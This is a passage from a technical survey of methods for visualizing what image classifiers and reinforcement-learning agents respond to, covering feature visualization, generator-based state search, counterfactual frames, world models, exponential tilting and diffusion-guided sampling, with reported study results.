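Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, changed the goal of the search. Their method no longer pushes a unit as high as possible. It collects about 50 real reference images and looks for a synthetic image that produces a similar spread of activations inside the network. Take one channel of one layer, and let $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(P)}$ be its activations at the $P$ positions in the image, sorted by size. The search minimizes

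$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(a_{(k)}(x) - \bar a_{(k)}\big)^2$$

summed over channels and layers, where $\bar a_{(k)}$ is the average of the $k$-th smallest activation over the reference images. A picture tiled with dog faces produces too many high values in the dog-face channels, so the loss discourages it. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target, which removes grass that merely happens to surround the animals.

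For images of ImageNet classes made from the classifier ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Classifier gives intended class | Distance from real images (FID, lower is closer) | CLIP gives intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

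DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but cannot visualize units inside the network. The last column is the most informative because CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, had no part in making the pictures, whereas VITAL optimizes something close to the FID distance. On 90 units inside ResNet50, a VITAL image activated its unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 strongest photographs about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO. Constrained synthesis can therefore produce images that activate a unit less than a well-chosen recorded photograph does.

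In one study, 58 people rated VITAL's images as clearer than those of the other methods and described them more accurately. Another 42 people did the task with covered photographs, and for inner units they were right 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO. Neither study had a group that saw only real images. A comparison with such a group matters especially for VITAL, because its references for inner units are the top real examples, which a researcher could just show people.

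VITAL also depends on those references. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. If every reference frame for a CoinRun feature contained a buzzsaw, weighting by contribution might make the buzzsaw fainter, but would not remove it if it contributed even a little. Sorting the activations also discards their positions, so the loss does little to constrain where a coin appears. The method already has trouble with complicated layouts in photographs, such as those of ambulances.

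### When to stop at this step

Recorded states are enough if the question is about the agent's usual behaviour and a description based on them predicts the target score on new recordings. To test the description, the researcher can write it down, run the agent on fresh levels and predict which of two frames will score higher, as Borowski's participants did. The pairs should include frames with middling scores and frames that separate the candidate causes. For the buzzsaw feature, frames that separate the causes would show platforms without buzzsaws and, if they occur, buzzsaws without platforms.

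Two things may always appear together, however long the agent plays. When the rules of the game force this, the ambiguity between them doesn't affect what the agent does in that game, as with the neurons $a$ and $b$ in the key-and-door world. But if the rules allow them to appear separately and the recording lacks such a case, the researcher needs a method that can produce one. The researcher also needs such a method for rare hazards and off-policy states.

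Penalized search is worth trying on the earliest layers because it takes little effort. In CoinRun, only the first layer gave Hilton and colleagues images comparable to those from an ImageNet classifier. Each unit in that layer takes input from a patch of seven by seven pixels, which is too small for most of the game's rules to matter.

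## Searching the latent space of a generator trained on the agent's experience

A generator can produce combinations that a recording lacks and still draw them in the style of the game. If the generator $g$ turns a vector $z$ into the input $x = g(z)$, the researcher adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z f(g(z))$$

The gradient for this search comes from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f(g(z))}{\partial z} = J_g(z)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

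The matrix $J_g(z)$ records how much each pixel changes when each number in $z$ changes, and the last factor is the gradient that free search follows. Multiplying by the matrix removes any change to the pixels that the generator cannot make by adjusting $z$, so the search cannot drift into static if the generator never produces it.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this approach for image classifiers as deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM). They used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of an ImageNet classifier. The training objective combined matching the original pixels, matching the original's features inside a classifier, and producing images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, would classify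 as real. During the search, they added a small penalty on the length of the generator's input vector and clipped each component to a range based on the values that real photographs produce. Clipping improved the images substantially.

Vectors from early layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while vectors from a late, fully connected layer gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in an early layer controls only a small patch of the image, so the search has to tune the patches separately, with nothing to control whether the whole picture contains one robin or four. The patches of a game frame also need to be coordinated, since the frame must contain exactly one player.

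A generator can also reintroduce an ambiguity that free search was meant to remove. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image synthesized for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained mostly on images of mowers on lawns may add grass regardless of what the neuron responds to. In CoinRun, every level ends with both a coin and a wall, so a generator trained on the agent's frames may draw the wall whether or not the neuron responds to it.

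In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) visualized neurons in a network that recognizes attributes of faces, using both ordinary feature visualization and a search of a face generator. The images from the two methods often shared distinctive facial features. But some features that appeared in run after run, such as the apparent gender of the face, were artifacts. The researchers also damaged one neuron by reversing the sign of its largest weights, up to 39 of them. Once enough weights were reversed, the search could no longer move away from the generator's average face. That face is also realistic, so a realistic result does not show that the neuron detects anything in the image.

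### A generator for game frames

Rupprecht and colleagues adapted the method to agents after searching over pixels failed on Atari games. The search failed even when they penalized total variation, blurred the image, or randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and cropped it. They then trained a generator on 10,000 frames recorded while the trained agent played, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step.

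The generator is a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder turns a frame $s$ into 100 means $\mu$ and 100 spreads $\sigma$, which describe a cloud of points in the latent space. The decoder takes a random point from that cloud and redraws the frame as $\hat s$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

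where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights.

The term $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how far the redrawn pixels are from the originals. An ordinary autoencoder counts every pixel equally, which is a problem in games like Pong. A frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 of them, so a ball covering four pixels makes up less than 0.06% of the total, and the decoder can leave it out at almost no cost. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted each pixel by how strongly it affects the agent's output:

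$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat s_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\partial \pi(s)/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j |\partial \pi(s)/\partial s_j|}$$

If half of the agent's sensitivity falls on the ball, the ball now gets half of the total weight. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

The term $\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \|A(s) - A(\hat s)\|^2$ penalizes differences between the agent's outputs $A$ on the original frame $s$ and the redrawn frame $\hat s$, so that the agent reacts to both in the same way. The last term keeps the clouds close to a standard Gaussian distribution, so a random vector from that distribution decodes to a plausible frame and gives the search a reasonable starting point.

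Many of these agents work by estimating a value $q_i$ for each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. To search for situations of a certain kind, Rupprecht and colleagues used smooth versions of the highest and lowest of these values:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}, \qquad m(q) = -M(-q)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer $M$ comes to the true maximum and $m$ to the true minimum. Minimizing $M$ finds states where the agent assigns a low value to even the best action. Maximizing $m$ finds states where it assigns a high value to even the worst action, and maximizing $M - m$ finds states where the choice of action matters a lot. A researcher can also raise the value of a single action, such as braking. In each case, the search penalizes moving away from the standard Gaussian.

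### Letting the agent play on reconstructions

If the generator loses a detail the agent needs, the search cannot find states that depend on it. To measure this loss, Rupprecht and colleagues had the agent play the real game while seeing only the generator's reconstruction of each frame. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

| Game | Plain autoencoder | Weighted pixels only | Full method | Real frames |
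|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Q*bert | 26 | 28 | 31 | 64 |
| Atlantis | 95 | 98 | 109 | 108 |

In Pong, the plain autoencoder made a winning agent lose, and the full method restored its original score. In Q*bert, the full method recovered little of the lost score, leaving the agent with less than half its usual total. The Q*bert generator must be distorting something the agent relies on, so an input found with it is much weaker evidence about the agent than one found in Pong.

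A good score on this test is necessary but not sufficient. The test uses reconstructions of frames from ordinary play, but a search selects vectors for their extreme scores, and the decoder may behave differently on those. The agent's score also does not measure whether a person would read the frame correctly, because $\mathcal{L}_a$ rewards any pixels that produce the right response, which could in principle include faint patterns that people do not notice.

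### What the samples showed and what they lacked

In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the agent gave a high value to a particular action, many of the results showed the oxygen nearly gone. This made sense for "up", but it also happened for every other action. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. When they watched it play several games, it mostly died by running out of oxygen, not by hitting enemies. They acknowledge that they could also have found this in the 10,000 recorded frames, but reviewing a handful of samples took much less time.

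Rupprecht and colleagues also trained an agent to drive fast in a simulated city without hitting anyone. In its training environment, pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. When they searched for states with a low expected return, they found scenes with other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none in which the car was about to hit a person. They inferred that the agent had not learned that hitting pedestrians was bad. When they moved it to an environment where people crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran those people over.

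The conclusion was right, but the samples were weaker evidence for it than the Seaquest samples were for the oxygen flaw. The driving argument depends on something missing from the samples, and the generator might have been unable to draw it. Its training frames came from a world with careful pedestrians, so they probably contained few or no near-collisions. Let $c$ be the probability that at least one sample would show a near-collision if the agent did give such states a low value. If an agent that ignores pedestrians would never produce such a sample, then finding none favours the hypothesis that it ignores them by a factor of

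$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

When the generator cannot draw near-collisions, $c$ is zero and the factor is 1, so we learn nothing from their absence. Suppose the generator can draw them, and they would make up a tenth of the low-value samples from an agent that avoids pedestrians. The chance of seeing none among 16 samples, the number Rupprecht and colleagues display, is then $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. The factor is a little over 5, which is useful but far from conclusive.

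The study lacks a simple control, in which the researcher passes a real frame with a person in front of the car through the encoder and decoder and checks whether the person is still there. If so, the researcher can answer the question directly from the agent's value for that frame. The study instead used the samples to make a good guess about what to test, and the second environment to prove it.

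### Changing a given frame

A generator can also show what would have to change in a particular frame for the agent to act differently. Researchers call the changed frame a counterfactual state. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to keep everything about an Atari frame except the information that predicts the agent's action. Their generator then redraws the frame from the encoder's output and a set of action probabilities. Changing the probabilities changes the parts of the frame linked to the action.

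They tested the method on two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, one of which could not see its own ship. Of 30 people who watched videos of both, 57% picked out the flawed agent. After seeing counterfactual states, 90% did, and 60% also identified what it could not see. The clue was again something missing, because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual states. This inference is safer than the one about pedestrians because there were two agents to compare. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) applied their own method to the same two agents, and in their example the ship changed for the normal agent but not for the flawed one.

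A second group of 30 people saw real frames instead. For each frame, Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently. The share of correct answers went from 63% to 47%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Even with so many frames to search, the nearest match often differed in many irrelevant ways, such as having far more enemies. In the studies of classifiers, real photographs did at least as well as synthetic images, but those studies did not need pairs of photographs that differed in only one respect.

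Huber and colleagues sort recorded frames by the action the agent takes and train a generator to convert frames from one group to another. The five agents tested took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the generated frames, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. Even with the better method, a large share of the generated frames are therefore wrong as explanations.

The agents receive the four latest frames, but the generator draws only one, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times to check the agents' action. Ghosts and the player keep moving, so the agents could rarely receive four identical frames in play. The percentages therefore describe how the agents respond to a scene in which nothing moves.

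In their user study, people who saw these counterfactual states scored 1.65 out of 3 on average when asked what mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only ordinary frames. However, they were no better at choosing which agent would survive longer or score more, and some complained about visual artifacts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a counterfactual frame with a more serious defect. The agent is supposedly moving left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen.

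Some environments don't need a generator because their observations can be edited directly. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, whose observations are lists of symbols. They could add a diamond or remove a pickaxe by editing the list, without changing any other entry. In about 96% of cases, the agent valued the state with both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it above the states missing one or both. Such edits avoid blur and half-drawn objects, but they don't guarantee that the game can reach the edited state.

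### From frames to sequences

A generator of single frames cannot show how an agent's actions lead to its later observations. *Saliency as causality*, the unfinished draft by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, addresses this by training a neural network to imitate CoinRun itself. The network contains the agent, whose weights stay fixed while the rest learns how the game responds. In simplified form, with $e_t$ for the simulated game's state and $a_t$ for the agent's action, each step computes $e_{t+1} = F(e_t, a_t)$. The latent vector $z$ influences how the sequence unfolds, and its effect passes from one step to the next:

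$$\frac{d e_{t+1}}{dz} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_t}\frac{d e_t}{dz} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}\frac{d a_t}{dz}$$

The second term is the influence that runs through the agent's actions. Because $F$ is a neural network and not game code, a researcher can compute its derivatives and use them to trace a late event back to an early observation.

In their slides, Chiswick and colleagues show searches for sequences in which the value estimate stays high, stays low, or rises or falls between the first half and the second. A sequence with falling value may show an unexpected failure developing. They also searched for chosen series of actions and for sequences that activate one neuron in the agent's memory. Most single neurons remained hard to interpret. Directions that combine several neurons looked more meaningful, but the draft has only a placeholder for what they represent.

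To test their interpretations, the team altered the agent's memory. Whenever its activity moved in the direction linked to buzzsaws, which kill the agent, they moved it in the direction linked to boxes, which are safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. But it has only a note to add the numbers, so readers can't judge how large the effect was or how often it failed to appear. The team also seems to have run the test in generated samples, not in CoinRun.

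The simulator stayed roughly realistic when the team replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, or with a program that always jumps right, which suggests that the network learned something about the game beyond the trained agent's habits. However, the team had to turn off the background images, and the simulated game sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, when it should have ended. The value estimate in CoinRun reflects the chance of soon reaching the coin, so because of this second fault, a search for high value throughout might favour sequences in which the agent gets the coin and then approaches another. Another game, CaveFlyer, looked too complex for a network of that size, although the team did not finish training on it. The agent always took its most probable action in these simulations, so they exclude anything it does only occasionally.

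### Explanations from learned world models

Some agents already contain a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses one such agent, DreamerV3, and trains a second model on the same experience in reverse order. Given an action that a person wanted and the result it would have had, the reverse model generates the state that should have come before.

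In a study by Singh and colleagues, an agent tried to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter after someone had moved, hidden or removed an object. Seventy people tried to identify the change from 16 possible answers. Those who saw the reverse model's pictures alongside the real scenes were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the real scenes. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent on a single fixed layout, so the reverse model's pictures showed the original kitchen, which people could compare with the changed one. A model trained only on the agent's experience is well suited to this task. For situations far from that experience, Singh and colleagues say the model would probably need data from wider exploration.

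A more basic limit concerns questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a boat steers straight ahead and ends up 2 metres to the right because of a current that nobody measured. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot, by itself, say where the boat would have ended up under the same current if it had steered left. The paper's remedy is to take the real outcome and add the difference between the model's two predictions:

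$$\hat s'_{\text{alt}} = s'_{\text{real}} + \big[m(s, a_{\text{alt}}) - m(s, a_{\text{real}})\big]$$

If the model predicts 0 metres for going straight and 5 metres to the left for steering left, the estimate is 3 metres to the left. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. It can fail at discontinuities, which are common in games because a one-pixel difference can determine whether the agent lands on a ledge or dies.

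Roboticists now use learned simulators to test policies before running them on hardware, and their results suggest how far to trust a failure found in such a simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team ran eight versions of a robot policy inside a video generator and compared the outcomes with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The team also edited hazards into the scenes, found potentially unsafe behaviours in the generated videos, and reproduced examples of them on real robots.

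Other simulators err in the opposite direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline models often show a task as completed after the robot has failed to grasp the object. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models reproduced the way a policy fails. One part of the benchmark uses conventional simulators as the reference. It pairs similar scenes between which a policy's success rate drops in those simulators, for example because a basket has moved. On RoboTwin, one of the two simulators used in this part, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the size of the change.

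This last result matters most for a search, because finding the point at which a policy starts to fail requires a simulator that is accurate there, and these models smooth out the transition. Researchers can still use them to find possible failures to test on the real system, as the Google DeepMind team did, but a search that finds no failure in them is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

### How a generator produces impossible states

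A generator that draws realistic images can still combine objects in impossible ways. In the key-and-door world, the agent's experience contains three states: no key and a shut door, a key and a shut door, and a key and an open door. Suppose a generator has a latent space of two numbers. It learns to draw a key when $z_1 = 1$ and no key when $z_1 = -1$, and to draw the door open when $z_2 = 1$ and shut when $z_2 = -1$. It reproduces all three states perfectly, but it also decodes $(-1, 1)$ into an open door and no key. A search that maximizes the neuron $a = 2d - k$ selects this impossible state because it has the highest score. A penalty on the length of $z$ doesn't help, since all four vectors have the same length.

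A different generator might have learned to draw a key whenever it draws an open door, and the search would then have returned the right answer. The training loss does not favor either generator, because both reproduce every training frame. Researchers also want generators to recombine elements of the training frames, since this is how a generator produces a legitimate scene that the recording lacks. But the generator has no information about which new combinations the rules allow.

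Other errors occur between real states. A decoder is a continuous function, so when a search moves from a latent vector for an enemy on the left to one for an enemy on the right, the frames in between may show a faint enemy in both places. Olson and colleagues obtained a Seaquest frame with two player submarines, although none of their generator's training frames had more than one.

In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) measured how often decoded scenes contain errors in a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II. They decoded vectors between pairs of real scenes and labelled the results by hand. About a third contained errors, such as partly drawn units or two copies of a building that should be unique.

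To reduce these errors, Yeh and colleagues encode each generated scene and decode it again. An autoencoder tends to redraw unusual things in a more familiar form, so a large difference between the two versions suggests an anomaly, and the search can adjust $z$ to reduce it. This cut the number of anomalies from 20 to 4 in 600 attempts when they generated counterfactual states by moving from one real scene towards another, but only from 48 to 46 when they followed the gradient of the target. Training the latent space to predict the agent's behaviour as well as to redraw scenes helped more, since without it the gradient method produced 107 anomalies. Yeh and colleagues used the model's predictions, not the agent, to decide whether a change had worked, so a counterfactual state could pass their test without affecting the agent as intended.

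The search may also leave the region of latent space that the decoder has learned to handle. Random vectors from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions almost all have a length close to 10, so the decoder gets little practice with vectors of length 30. Rupprecht and colleagues discourage such vectors with the penalty

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big)$$

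which grows with the square of the distance that the means move from zero. But it only sets a price, and the search will pay it if the target score rises enough. When Szabó and colleagues lowered a similar penalty, their faces turned into caricatures. A high penalty has the opposite fault, since it returns something close to the average frame whatever the neuron responds to. Clipping, as in DGN-AM, sets a firm limit on each number but not on their combinations. Diffusion models can estimate more directly how probable an image is.

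Finally, a generator learns little about places the agent rarely goes. In the recordings of Rupprecht and colleagues, 10% of actions are random, which adds variety near the agent's usual path but seldom takes it far away. With six possible actions, the chance that random choices produce five particular moves in a row is $(0.1/6)^5$, or about one in a billion. If the agent would not make those moves by itself, 10,000 frames will almost certainly not show where they lead.

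The pixel weighting that preserved the ball in Pong makes this problem worse in one respect. It gives little weight to anything that hardly affects the agent's output, so training does little to improve how the generator draws those things. If the driving agent ignored pedestrians, its generator may have learned to draw them poorly as a result. A researcher who suspects that an agent is overlooking an object should train the generator with equal weight on every pixel, or with extra weight on that object.

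## Weighting the search by a learned probability of inputs

A generator for the key-and-door world could still produce a frame showing an open door without a key, and the search objective did not penalize that frame. A generative prior estimates the probability $p(x)$ of each input, so the search can weigh the target score against that probability.

### The exponential tilt

Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution of inputs instead of a single best one. Let $p$ be the natural distribution, which for an agent could be how often it receives each observation, and let $s(x)$ be the target score. The aim is a distribution $q$ whose average score is at least $m$ and which otherwise stays as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

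$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose an observer sees inputs drawn from $q$ and has to judge whether they came from $q$ or $p$. The KL divergence is the average evidence each input provides for $q$ over $p$, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when an input with positive probability under $q$ has zero probability under $p$.

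The closest distribution that meets the requirement is the exponential tilt of $p$:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The proof is short. A KL divergence is never negative, so for any $q$,

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\beta).$$

If $\beta \ge 0$ makes the average score under $q_\beta$ exactly $m$, then any $q$ with an average score of at least $m$ has a KL divergence from $p$ of at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$, and only $q_\beta$ reaches this minimum. A suitable $\beta$ is easy to find by trial because the average score under $q_\beta$ rises steadily with $\beta$. If $p$ already has an average score of $m$ or more, $\beta$ is zero and the answer is $p$.

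The number $\beta$ sets how much score counts relative to probability. Each extra point of score multiplies an input's odds by $e^\beta$, which is about 20 when $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs with nonzero probability under $p$.

In the key-and-door world, the agent spends 60% of its time at (0, 0), 30% at (1, 0) and 10% at (1, 1). The neuron's activations in these states are 0, −1 and 1. With $\beta = 3$, the three weights are 0.6, $0.3e^{-3} \approx 0.015$ and $0.1e^{3} \approx 2.01$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 77% for (1, 1), the open door with the key, and 23% for (0, 0). The impossible state (0, 1) has the highest activation, 2, but its weight is $0 \times e^6 = 0$. If $p$ is exact, no value of $\beta$ can produce an impossible state.

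### Thresholds on the score

A researcher could instead keep every input that scores above a threshold and discard the rest, which is roughly the same as taking the top examples from a recording. Zhou and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and call the tilt a soft one because only the average score has to reach the target. Both terms refer to the score, and in either case $p$ determines whether an impossible state can be included.

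They identify three biases of hard thresholds. First, the inputs that pass a high threshold tend to score just above it, so the examples show what barely activates a feature. Second, thresholds are unstable. Raising one slightly removes some inputs altogether, which makes the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one infinite, whereas a small change in $\beta$ produces a small divergence. Third, a threshold moves the distribution further from $p$ than is needed to reach the same average score.

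The key-and-door neuron shows this last effect. Keeping only states with an activation of at least 0 removes (1, 0), where the agent spends 30% of its time, and leaves an average activation of 0.14, with a KL divergence of 0.36. A tilt with $\beta \approx 0.94$ gives the same average with a divergence of 0.16, and it keeps (1, 0) but reduces its share to 12%.

To see how large the differences can be, Zhou and colleagues built a toy problem in which $p$ consists of four clusters of points in a plane. The score depends on a point's direction from the centre and runs from 0 to 8. They adjusted the threshold and $\beta$ so that both methods had the same average score.

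| Average score | Distance from $p$, threshold | Distance from $p$, tilt | Shift when the average rises by 0.08, threshold | Same shift, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The distances are total variation distances, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The tilt has a consistent but moderate advantage, and both methods move far from $p$ when the target is high.

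Thresholds still suit some questions better. The distribution $p(x \mid s(x) > m)$ directly describes what the agent sees when a neuron fires above $m$. If most of those frames score just above $m$, a researcher studying ordinary behaviour should want to know that. The tilt is more useful for following how the inputs change as the score rises.

### From a single peak to a range of samples

The logarithm of the tilt is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ minus a constant. Maximizing it is the same as penalized search with $R(x) = -\log p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so penalties on blur or colour are rough, hand-written substitutes for $-\log p$. This search returns only the peak of the distribution, which in many dimensions can be very unlike a typical sample. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the most probable vector is zero, but Zhou and colleagues derive a bound showing that the chance of drawing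 a vector shorter than 5 is less than one in a million.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, had already replaced the climb to a peak with sampling. For a classifier and a chosen class $y$, each step changes the image $x$ by

$$\epsilon_1\,\nabla_x \log p(x) \;+\; \epsilon_2\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3\,\xi$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $\xi$ is random noise. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards images that are more probable in general, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the class, and the noise keeps the process from settling on one image. This is a tilt with $s(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$, where the ratio $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$ corresponds to $\beta$. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero gives the free search that produces fooling images.

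The step needs only the gradient of $\log p$, which a denoising autoencoder can approximate. This is a network trained to remove noise from its input. If $R(x)$ is its cleaned version of $x$ and the noise had variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Noise usually makes an image less probable, so the correction points back towards more probable ones.

This worked poorly on pixels, because the autoencoder modelled images badly and the samples changed slowly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied it to the latent space of DGN-AM, their earlier generator method. DGN-AM had tended to produce the same composition each time, such as a close-up of one cardoon flower on a green background. The best version of the new method produced much more varied images. For a neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, it generated human faces, dog faces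 and the windows of a house, whereas a single best image would have shown at most one of these.

The learned prior could constrain the search too much or too little. A large $\epsilon_1$ pulled samples towards generic images that no longer showed the class. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, the sampler still found some unrecognizable images with high-scoring captions.

### Steering a diffusion model with words

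Diffusion models have since provided much better priors. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in stages. Many also accept a text prompt, so a researcher can search over prompts instead of pixels.

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, feed the generated image to the network under study and use the gradient of the target score to adjust the prompt. They search for

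$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(G(t, z))\big]$$

where $G$ is the diffusion model, $z$ is its starting noise and $t$ is a prompt. Part of the prompt consists of free vectors that need not match any word. The method draws new noise at every step, because otherwise the prompt would fit one particular noise pattern and could not generate varied images.

For one ImageNet classifier, the images for "bee" showed flowers and no bee. Those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees, and those for "flagpole" showed the American flag. The surroundings can therefore be enough to produce the label, although these images do not show that the classifier ignores bees. Pennisi and colleagues also used the method to sort features automatically into those that respond to the object and those that respond to its surroundings. For animals, their labels agreed with human annotations more than 80% of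 the time in classes where the annotators had put all five main features in the same group. In mixed classes, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to poor annotations. They also report that some runs get stuck and produce unclear images, depending on the starting seed.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the prompt to real words so that people can read it. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a …", and the search adjusts vectors placed before the sentence to change which words BERT predicts. The gradient reaching these vectors through the diffusion model was too weak, so the method also records the word with the best average score for each blank and trains BERT's prediction towards it.

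On 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier recognized the intended class in about 75% of images generated from DEXTER's prompts, compared with 65% when the prompt was just the class name. Almost all of the gain came from the 15 classes for which the classifier relied on surroundings. Recognition rose from 43% to 63% for those classes and from 86% to 88% for the other 15. This pattern makes sense if the additional words in DEXTER's prompts named surroundings that the classifier uses.

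The drawback is that a prompt can reach only those distributions that some prompt produces. The identity used to derive the tilt also gives the cost. For any $q$ whose average score is at least $m$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

so the best prompt moves further from natural images than the tilt does, by at least its own divergence from the tilt. Zhou and colleagues argue that this cost is small for class labels, which have names, and large for internal features that are hard to put into words. When they ran DEXTER on a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. That was one feature in a rival team's test, but the problem is likely to be worse for game agents. A phrase can hardly specify an enemy's position to within a few pixels or the exact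 grey of a speed square.

### Guiding the diffusion model directly

Zhou and colleagues remove the prompt and let the feature's activation steer the image while it forms. Their method, EnergyDPS, repeats three operations at each stage $i$ of denoising. It estimates the finished image $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$, computes how $s(\hat x_0)$ would change if $x_i$ changed, and adds that gradient to the ordinary denoising step:

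$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\, s(\hat x_0)$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the image that the model would have produced without guidance, and $\zeta_i$ is a step size.

This only approximates the tilt. An exact sampler would use the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i]$, which accounts for every clean image that could have produced the noisy one. EnergyDPS instead uses the score of one estimated image. Suppose a noisy frame from the key-and-door world is equally likely to come from (0, 0) or (1, 1). The average of the two shows half a key and a half-open door, and its activation is 0.5. At $\beta = 3$, the approximation therefore gives 1.5, while the exact log expectation is about 2.4. The early steps thus depend on how the network responds to blurred mixtures that never occur, even if the final image looks real. An exact correction would require training a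 separate network for each target, which Zhou and colleagues consider impractical for thousands of features.

They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent image network, using 100 features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer to reach activations similar to those of the top photographs. Four people then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it. Their scores averaged 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer. The raters differed widely. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The blind comparison did not include real photographs, and nobody had to predict how the features would respond to new images.

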